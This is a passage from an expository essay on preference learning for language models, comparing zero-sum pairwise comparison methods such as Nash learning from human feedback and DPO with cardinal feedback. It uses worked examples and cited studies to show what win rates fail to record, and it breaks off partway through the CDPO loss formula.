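# What is lost by modeling helpfulness as zero-sum competition between responses

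## How comparing two responses becomes a constant-sum game

A language model first learns to predict text from very large collections of writing. It then learns from people's judgments of its output to give answers they find helpful. For most of those judgments, a person reads a request and two answers, then picks the better one. Training on such choices is called preference learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

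Game theory offers one way to describe this training. Each answer is a move by one of two players, and whatever one player gains the other loses, as in chess. Helpfulness may not fit this description, since two answers can both help the person who asked or both do harm. Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters. Some hold that comparisons are the only judgments people give reliably. Others want raters to report how much better the winner was, and still others want every response to meet a minimum standard, however good the other response is.

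### From one choice to a win rate

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written π, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

Suppose 100 raters see a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and 73 of them choose y. Their choices give an estimate of 0.73 for P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ for that prompt. A preference model is a function that gives this probability for any prompt and pair of responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests building one by showing a second language model both responses, asking it which is better, and adjusting it until its answers match human choices.

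The win rate of policy π against policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that a rater prefers the response from π, averaged over many draws of a prompt and a response from each policy. Every policy has a win rate of one half against itself.

A win rate always describes a pair of policies. In a test on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge, Munos and colleagues trained one model only to beat the model it had started from. The trained model won 94% of comparisons with that starting model, but the same model won 15% of comparisons with one trained by ordinary RLHF. Win rate still deserves attention because Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that under certain conditions it is the only kind of evaluation that rests on preference data alone.

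### Why the payoffs add up to one

A rater who must pick one of two responses gives out exactly one win. The two probabilities therefore cover every case:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1

If 73 of 100 raters choose y, the other 27 choose y′, so the two shares add up to 1. This remains true after averaging over prompts and responses, so the win rates of two policies against each other also add up to 1. In the corresponding game, two players each choose a policy and receive its win rate against the other player's policy. The player who chose π receives P(π ≻ π′) and the player who chose π′ receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The total is 1 whichever policies they choose, which makes the game constant-sum. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), subtracts one half from each payoff, so the total becomes 0 and a 73% win rate becomes +0.23 for one player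 and −0.23 for the other. The subtraction doesn't change how either player ranks the available choices, so the constant-sum and zero-sum games are equivalent.

The total number of wins is constant because the rater must pick the better of two responses. A rater gives out one win whether they find both responses excellent or both dangerous.

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, sets the following goal for training:

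π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) )

We score each candidate policy π by its worst case, which is its win rate against the opponent π′ that does best against it. We then choose the candidate with the highest worst-case win rate.

No policy π can guarantee itself a win rate above one half, because an opponent can always copy it. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem establishes that, in games of this kind, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other player can hold it. Call that value v. Since the players have the same options and their payoffs add up to 1, v must equal 1 − v, so v is one half. Some policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent.

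If both players use π*, each receives one half. A player who switches to another policy π receives 1 − P(π* ≻ π), which is at most one half, so the switch gains nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, which is why π* is a Nash policy. Cai and colleagues interpret such a policy as the aligned one because no competitor can systematically beat it.

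The machinery earns its keep when preferences run in a circle. Munos and colleagues give a case with three raters and three responses. One rater ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two raters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No list of scores can reproduce that pattern. The game still has a solution, which is to give each response a third of the time, and against that mixture every response wins exactly half its comparisons. (Voting theorists know such mixtures as maximal lotteries.)

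The constant total depends on the choice of payoff, and Zhang and Ranganath remark that "aligning to preferences is not inherently a constant sum endeavor". If each player's payoff is the logarithm of its probability of winning, for example, the payoffs total −1.39 in an even match and −1.62 in a 73-to-27 split. But each payoff still depends only on the probability of winning, so giving up the constant sum does not by itself recover any information that the comparison failed to record.

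### One model on both sides

Training two large models against each other takes a lot of computing resources and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one model is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start from the same policy and update by the same rule face the same losses at every step. Their policies therefore stay identical, so the second copy is redundant and a single model can train against itself, a method called self-play.

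In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) turn this into a short loop. The current model generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares them with one another to estimate each response's average win rate against the current model's output. Training then raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less. The updated model generates the next batch. In the idealized version, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size.

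Without a constraint, such a loop can push a model toward text unlike anything the raters saw, where the preference model predicts poorly. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Munos and colleagues say it can also keep a model near a policy already known to be safe. Their game subtracts each player's penalty from its own payoff and adds it to the opponent's, so the payoffs still add up to 1, and the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Their best summarizers,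 trained against a blend of the current model and the reference model, beat both the one trained only against itself and the one trained only against the reference.

The players exist only in training, where the opponent's role is to supply hard comparisons. Cai and colleagues describe it as "an adversarial comparator". A user receives only one response, and a good response takes nothing from anyone else. No one claims that users are competing, so the objection to the constant-sum model has to concern the information in the payoff, which is all that training passes on to the model people use.

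### Two prompts with the same data

Most RLHF systems do not use a general preference model. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))

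Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. A reward model is a network trained on recorded choices to produce these scores.

Suppose one user asks for a spreadsheet formula, and both responses are correct, but one explains the formula a little more clearly. Another user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take with other medicine, and both responses give a dangerous dose, but one dose is a little lower. A response's worth is its value measured from a meaningful zero, so a harmful response has negative worth. Suppose the spreadsheet responses have worth 9 and 8, the painkiller responses have worth −8 and −9, and raters judge by worth, which serves as the Bradley-Terry score.

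| Comparison | Worth of the better response | Worth of the other | Difference | Better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet prompt | 9 | 8 | 1 | 73% |
| Painkiller prompt | −8 | −9 | 1 | 73% |
| Painkiller prompt, refusal against the lower dose | 0 | −8 | 8 | 99.97% |

In the top two rows, the better response wins 73% of the time. Adding raters can't distinguish the two pairs, because it only makes the estimate of that 73% more precise. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Here, subtracting 17 from the spreadsheet scores gives the painkiller scores.

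The shift also has no effect on the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two responses half the time, and β is 0.1. Training then makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as the other one on both prompts. The user with the spreadsheet almost always gets the clearer explanation and the user with the painkiller almost always gets a dangerous dose, but both outcomes score equally well under the training objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, by raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. The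 shift cancels there too. It also has no effect in self-play, because the better response wins 62% of the time against an even mixture of the two on either prompt, so the update is the same.

A third response to the painkiller prompt could refuse to name a dose. It would neither help nor harm, so its worth would be 0, which is 8 points more than the lower dose. Raters who judge by worth would prefer the refusal to the lower dose more than 99.9% of the time, though whether real raters judge refusals this favorably is a separate empirical question. Without a KL penalty, adding the refusal changes the Nash policy from always naming the lower dose to always refusing. Both policies are correct solutions to their own games, but the first names a dangerous dose because the only alternative was a worse one.

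### What a win leaves out

A win does not record the zero point, the level at which a response stops helping and starts to harm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". This hardly matters for ranking responses to a single prompt, but it does matter for choosing across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, yet the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also trained matched models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two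 sizes, the models without it scored slightly higher on pairwise comparisons, picking the winner 76.1% of the time against 75.3%, but the responses they selected from the whole pool were worse by 0.12 points.

The same experiments also give some support to comparison data. Three of the six reward models were trained only on pairs, and their unaltered scores still selected much better responses than chance would. Bradley-Terry training does not determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. The networks seem to have learned sensible levels anyway, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

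A win probability does contain something like the size of the difference between two responses. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, a 73% chance of winning means a lead of one point. But a point doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality, because a small gap that raters judge carefully and a large gap that they judge erratically can both produce 73%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preference data alone cannot separate the average quality of a response from the spread of opinion about it. It proposes collecting two extra labels on single responses, each recording whether the response clears a fixed threshold. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) argues that data may be steadier without the size of the difference, because people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give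 either one a calibrated score.

Even when the scores are right, win rate barely distinguishes a large lead from a much larger one. A response that leads by 8 points wins 99.97% of the time, so a lead of 80 can add only 0.03 percentage points. Suppose a policy beats its rival by one point on each of nine prompts, but on a tenth gives a response that scores −8 where the rival's scores 9. Its win rate is about 66%, even though it gains 9 points in total and loses 17. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to the whole family of Nash methods in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They argue that an average of wins cannot distinguish a policy that occasionally produces a catastrophe from one that never does. Munos and colleagues themselves show that the policy with the highest average score can differ from the one with the highest win rate. In their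 example, a policy must either give a response with score 0 twice as often as one with score 2.20, or always give a third response with score 0.69. The mixture has the higher average, 0.73, but loses to the third response in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

Finally, a win doesn't show how a response compares with options that weren't offered. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied the common practice of drawing N responses and sending the user the one with the highest score. When every draw is bad, the user gets the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that reached the user more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting raters reject every response shown. Rejection is then an option with a score of zero, and a positive score means that raters prefer the response to nothing. What counts as zero depends on the request,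 since raters forgive more in a poem than in a factual answer, but it is enough to distinguish the spreadsheet pair from the painkiller pair. Raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could already choose "Neither response is valid", but preprocessing removed the examples with that label.

The Nash objective avoids this gap in principle, because its inner minimum is taken over every possible opponent, including one that refuses. But the opponents in practice come from the model. If the model refuses the painkiller question once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 2,000 batches of five responses will contain a refusal. If it never refuses, the multiplicative update of Wu and colleagues can't make refusal more likely, because it multiplies a probability of zero.

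## The case for judging responses only against each other

Supporters of training on comparisons alone can accept that a comparison doesn't record whether either response was helpful or how much better the winner was. They can argue that developers often need neither fact, and that supplying them means adding assumptions the raters never made. To pick the clearer of two spreadsheet explanations, a rater only has to judge the two texts. Scoring one of them 8 out of 10 also requires deciding what an 8 means, and the next rater may decide differently.

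### What preference data can support

Zhang and Ranganath give the most formal version of this defense. They ask which evaluations of a model rest only on preference data. To collect such data, a developer chooses some prompts and two models to answer them, and a rater marks the better response in each pair. Since the developer picks the prompts and the models, we can learn from the data only how likely raters are to prefer one response to another.

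An evaluation here is any rule that takes a model, a set of prompts, the raters' preferences and a fixed opponent, and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath require it to meet two conditions.

Preference-consistency applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt x, the model always gives response y, and its opponent always gives y₀. It requires the evaluation to equal h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a higher chance of winning always means a higher score. Without this condition, a model that gave only responses raters reject could still score well.

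Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like model 1 on 70% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 30%, its evaluation is 0.7 times that of model 1 plus 0.3 times that of model 2. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents, so each response counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Only one family of evaluations meets both conditions:

evaluation of π = average of h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x)) over prompts x, responses y from π, and responses y₀ from the opponent

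If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The proof uses the fact that any policy is a mixture of policies that each always give one response, and that prompts and opponents break down in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore makes the evaluation a weighted sum of the simplest cases, and preference-consistency determines the value of each case. For example, suppose a model gives response A 70% of the time and response B 30% of the time, and its opponent always gives the same response. If A beats that response 80% of the time and B beats it 40% of the time, the evaluation must be 0.7 × h(0.8) + 0.3 × h(0.4), which is 68% for the ordinary win rate.

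The theorem rules out some measures that developers use. One is the share of recorded pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. This measure ignores how often the model would produce either response. The theorem also rules out DPO's training loss. A model can lower that loss by ranking the recorded pairs better, even as its win rate falls because it shifts probability toward poor responses that appear in no pair. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers who train with DPO to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate.

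The theorem does not specify h, and the choice matters because h applies before the averaging. The earlier policy, which leads its rival by one point on nine prompts and trails by 17 points on a tenth, has an ordinary win rate of 66%. If h is instead the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which under the Bradley-Terry model turns each probability back into a lead in points, the same policy scores −0.8 and ranks below its rival. Both evaluations satisfy the theorem, and nothing in the preference data favors one over the other. In experiments with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, Zhang and Ranganath tried three choices of h, and none was consistently best. How far training had reduced the loss predicted the final win rate much better than the choice of h did. But they measured success by ordinary win rate, which barely reflects a rare large deficit.

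Both conditions concern fidelity to the data. The better response wins 73% of the time in both the spreadsheet pair and the painkiller pair, and one function h applies to every prompt, so preference-consistency already requires the same mark for both pairs. A user who received the dangerous dose would have good reason to reject that condition, and the theorem doesn't justify keeping it. The theorem does show that a developer who wants the two marks to differ must add something to the pair labels, such as a rating, a rule or a refusal that the responses can be compared against. Zhang and Ranganath limit their own conclusion in the same way, describing it as "based on preference data alone".

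### One prompt with a clear best response

A developer who only has to find the best response to one prompt may need only comparisons. Adding the same constant to every response's worth doesn't change which response is best. In the painkiller example, the refusal has worth 0 and the two doses have worth −8 and −9. Adding 17 to each gives 17, 9 and 8, and the refusal is still highest. Training doesn't need to establish that harm begins below 0, because the refusal is one of the options and beats both doses directly.

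Zhang and Ranganath prove a more general version. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response has the best possible win rate against every opponent, whichever h the developer chooses. This is because a response's chance of winning rises with its score, whatever the opponent answers. The dispute over h therefore doesn't matter for a model that is free to give its best response to every prompt, since it never has to accept one large loss in return for nine small wins.

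The argument depends on several conditions:

- The best response must be among the candidates. Otherwise comparison finds the least bad one, such as the lower of two dangerous doses.
- Raters must agree on which response is best and must actually prefer it. They may not if a confident tone impresses them more than accuracy, or if they dislike refusals.
- The model must be able to give that response every time. If a penalty forces it to spread its probability over several responses, the best mixture depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their order.
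- The developer must not have to choose between prompts, for example when deciding which responses to keep as training data or which requests a human should review.
- Choosing a response must be the whole decision. A company that could send medical questions to a pharmacist instead needs to know whether the model's best answer is good enough, and adding a constant erases exactly that.

There is some evidence that ignoring the constant makes training more efficient. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Four, including DPO, are pairwise and use only the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. All eight learned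 from the same labels, and the researchers tuned the settings of each. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods reached win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and the pointwise methods reached 13.5% to 17.3%. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups did about equally well, and a pointwise method had the highest win rate on a summarization task.

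Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of a model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together. Pairwise training doesn't reward these shifts, which would leave more capacity for difficult pairs. This fits the invariance argument well. However, the benchmarks also measured win rates, so no method could gain by learning the right overall score level for each prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed that level from reward scores and then chose responses across prompts, the chosen responses got worse. All eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared also learned from pair labels, so their experiment doesn't test whether raters should give scores as well.

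### When a group's preferences run in a circle

When raters don't agree on a best response, a game can represent preferences that a list of scores cannot, as with the three raters whose rankings ran in a circle. Munos and colleagues also describe a population split into three equal groups that compare three responses, here called A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs.

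A random person comparing A with B has a one-third chance of being from the first group, which always chooses B. Otherwise they choose B half the time. B therefore wins with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the other pairs work the same way.

| Response | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
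| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

People prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, each by two to one. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair. In the game, a policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always answers B. The Nash policy is again the even mixture in the last column.

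The contrast is sharper when the groups are slightly unequal. If the first group is 32% of the population and the others are 34% each, response A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score by a small margin, and a policy that maximizes the score always answers A. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink to 32.5% each, the same method always answers B. The Nash policy moves only from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 32.5% A, 32.5% B and 35% C. Munos and colleagues consider the Nash policy a better match for a divided population. They add that when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. A preference model largely avoids this because it takes both responses as input.

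Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath suggest that the benefit depends on the data. They trained reward models and general preference models on two datasets, treating another model's labels as the correct answers. On the OpenAssistant data, where people had ranked the responses to each prompt, the reward model predicted the winner slightly more often (82.8% against 80.5%). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has no such ranking, the general preference model did better (85.2% against 81.4%).

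Some cycles don't reflect real disagreement. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked Llama 3 models to compare sets of three responses. The 8-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single judge, so disagreement between judges can't explain the cycles, and the larger model's lower rate suggests that many of them are mistakes. A model that can represent any pattern of preferences will learn these mistakes along with the real disagreements.

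Supporters of measuring strength also object that cycles appear because each vote counts equally however much the voter cares. If we could add up how much each response is worth to each voter, the totals would rank the three responses or leave them tied, and the cycle would disappear. Defenders of comparison reply that adding requires a common unit, such as what each person would pay for the better response, and that choosing the unit is a further assumption. They get some support from voting theory's results on the Nash policy's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the policy delivers. But a Nash policy exists whatever the quality of the options. If A, B and C all named dangerous doses, the same preferences would give the same even mixture.

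### Do judges compare better than they score?

The practical argument for comparing responses is that it gives more consistent data. Raters don't have to agree on what a score of 8 means, and they may notice differences they would miss if they scored each response separately. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models acting as judges, since developers now widely use them in place of human raters.

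*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found 4.5 times as much noise in rankings based on a language model's scores (35.65) as in its direct comparisons (7.85). Experts graded 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and the language model Qwen3-14B then scored each piece and compared 1,037 pairs, five times each. Under the paper's noise model, the better of two pieces one expert point apart wins with probability Φ(1/noise), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 51% of the time by score and 55% by comparison, while chance would give 50%.

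The judge's scores had almost no relation to the experts' grades (R² was 0.003), so the ratio mainly shows that this judge could not score creative writing. It was also poor at comparing pieces. Even when the experts' grades differed by four points, it picked the better piece only 56% of the time, although that figure comes from 53 pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model by having it compete with other models, mostly ones with Elo ratings close to its own. It won 51.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on scores given to each response separately. The two training runs used different judges, so the small gap can't be attributed to comparison alone.

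Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *MENLO*. They collected 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two responses that people had graded from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. Eight language models then graded the responses, either one at a time or side by side. Side-by-side grading brought all eight closer to the human grades. The models' grades agreed with the human grades on which response was better, or that the two were tied, 37% to 45% of the time when the models saw one response at a time and 50% to 59% of the time when they saw both. Adding three graded examples to the prompt helped much less than showing a second response.

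The judges in this study graded each response on a fixed scale and never had to name a winner. Seeing the second response helped them use the scale. The result therefore supports showing responses together, but it gives no reason to discard the grades. The human raters had also seen both responses at once, which may have made it easier for the judges' side-by-side grades to match theirs.

Coarse scores explain part of the difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of the pairs tied. When asked which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always picked a winner, and its choices recovered differences that the tied scores did not show.

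The advantage is less clear for human raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people rate two responses separately on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. Agreement on the preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.843 once the researchers kept only the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those differed widely. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. For the separate helpfulness ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports agreement of 0.706 before the final filtering and 0.791 after it. Agreement was therefore higher for preferences only after filtering, which included removing pairs on which raters disagreed widely.

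The preferences added detail that the ratings missed, since raters consistently favored one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the two kinds of data performed nearly equally well. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on which response won scored 91.5, or 92.7 when stronger preferences counted for more. Training on ratings and then on the weighted preferences gave 93.7, so each kind of data seems to contain information the other lacks.

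### When comparison misleads the judge

Putting two responses side by side also draws attention to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its factual content. Four open-weight models then judged the pairs again. Their verdicts changed in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses directly, and in 9% when they scored each one separately.

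The lower figure is partly due to how often scores tie. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the same judges responses of equal quality, the judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring each response separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. Identical scores were correct there, but a judge that gives almost every response the same score will also rarely change its verdict.

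Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the right answer was known. Each prompt came with formatting instructions, and a program checked whether the responses followed them. With plain wording, both methods usually identified the response that followed the instructions. When the researchers made the incorrect response more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response had broken only one or two of three instructions. The accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. In this test at least, tone affected separate scores less, and they still reflected the errors.

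*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that comparisons agree better with human judgments than separate scores do, but favor length and tone more, a bias human judges share. Separate scores are also easier to manipulate with text written for that purpose.

Comparisons can also be unstable when the responses are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. When the models scored the responses separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan chose close pairs, so ordinary data should show fewer reversals. If a developer records only one verdict for a close pair, the label looks the same as one from a lopsided pair.

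Repeating the question reduces this kind of noise. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct a bias toward assertive prose, which will affect most of the 11 verdicts too. It improves reliability, which means getting the same answer again, without improving validity, which means that the answer measures what the developer wants to know. A judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly reliable, but its verdicts would only measure length.

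A measurement that is mostly noise can't be valid, which is a strong argument for comparison. The creative-writing scores that Zhao and colleagues collected are too noisy to support a minimum standard. But a reliable comparison is valid only for the question the judge was asked. If two responses both recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller, every rater might correctly prefer the lower one, and the user would still receive a dangerous dose. Someone has to judge separately whether the dose is safe, and the results of Whitehouse and colleagues suggest doing so with both responses in view.

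## The case for measuring how much better one response is

Comparisons may be enough for a model that can give its best response to every prompt, but real models cannot. One set of weights produces every answer, so training that improves one answer can make another worse, and the developer has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better, cannot settle whether it is. They want raters to give cardinal feedback, which also records how much better the response is.

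### One large improvement against two small ones

Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on three equally common prompts. On one prompt, Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice that Model B leaves in place, an improvement worth 100. On the other two, B has better spelling and style, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counts wins picks B, even though A is ahead by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6 in total value. B would need more than 500 such improvements to outweigh the medical correction.

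To test whether training makes such trades, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO trades some prompts against others with no information about which trades are good. The result is suggestive at most, because loss on a held-out pair can also rise when the label is wrong or the model generalizes badly, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer for the user.

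### Why more comparisons don't help

The main theorem states that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons, however many, can pick the developer's favorite feasible model in every case. The feasible models are those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained model. The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences among whole models satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Together, these axioms mean that the developer ranks models as if by adding up the worth of their responses, each weighted by how often the model gives it.

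The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better response to a request to polish a letter. One developer runs a pharmacy's help line, and another runs a writing tool. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparison data are identical, but the first developer prefers model 1 overall and the second prefers model 2. An algorithm that receives the same data must return the same model to both, so one developer gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

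Everyone in this proof agrees about every response, so this problem differs from the one where voters care to different degrees. The proof doesn't show how often an algorithm will fail or how badly. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies the worst case. It treats a pretrained model as a stock of strategies, and later training as learning which strategy to use for which query. There are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so many queries have to share a strategy.

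Suppose one strategy must serve three queries. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, strategy B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C is worth 0.9 on each. C isn't the best on any query and loses to A on two of them, but its total is 2.7, against 2 for A and 1 for B. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that cases like this exist for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons, even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free. In the worst case, the best reachable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

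They suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and revise its reasoning, is a strategy like C. It helps the model solve some hard problems it would otherwise get wrong, but makes its answers to easy ones longer. For each of 50 questions, they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to judge two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and it preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the judge had no reason to value the extra checking, so backtracking can keep losing single comparisons even though it is generally useful.

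The same work shows that a known voting rule keeps the worst-case loss to a constant factor if it can also use a few direct judgments of value. The number of judgments it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Developers who already have large sets of comparisons could therefore supplement them with cardinal feedback instead of replacing them.

### What a high win rate measures

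The Bradley-Terry model seems to avoid this problem, since it converts how often a response wins into a distance between scores. Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that raters never err. If raters err more often when two responses are close in quality, their mistakes contain information about the size of the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that error-free comparisons reveal only an order, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal cardinal information.

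Raters seem to be less consistent about small differences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The preferences they had called slight were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

A win rate measures how easily people can see a difference, which may not match how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare two corrections. One removes an obvious spelling error from an otherwise identical response, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly every rater would choose the corrected version in both cases. If both win 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives both a lead of 4.6 points, and training on those scores therefore rewards both corrections equally.

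They add that most datasets contain only one judgment for each pair, so the data don't show how often people would choose each response. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can estimate that frequency from many similar pairs. The estimate still covers only how often people would choose the correction, which for the spelling error is nearly always. Their statistical evidence against the Bradley-Terry model is also weaker. They show that the values raters assign to improvements don't follow a logistic distribution across the dataset, but Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses. It allows the true differences in value to vary from pair to pair in any way.

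Zhao, Dai and Awasthi raise a stronger objection, that a developer has to know in advance how noise relates to value, because the choices themselves don't reveal which noise model is correct. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the sum of the two values, which is also a Bradley-Terry model. If the responses to one prompt are worth 2 and 1, and the responses to another are worth 200 and 100, the better response wins 67% of comparisons on both prompts. A developer can't tell from these frequencies that the second prompt matters a hundred times more. In this setting the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

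### Putting a price on an improvement

If choices between responses don't show how much better one is, raters have to supply that information. Whitfill and Slocum don't consider a five-point rating enough, because a response rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. They borrow a method from experimental economics and ask raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, assuming each extra dollar matters equally to the person paying.

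Their training method, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), replaces the DPO loss for each pair with

(β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − w)²

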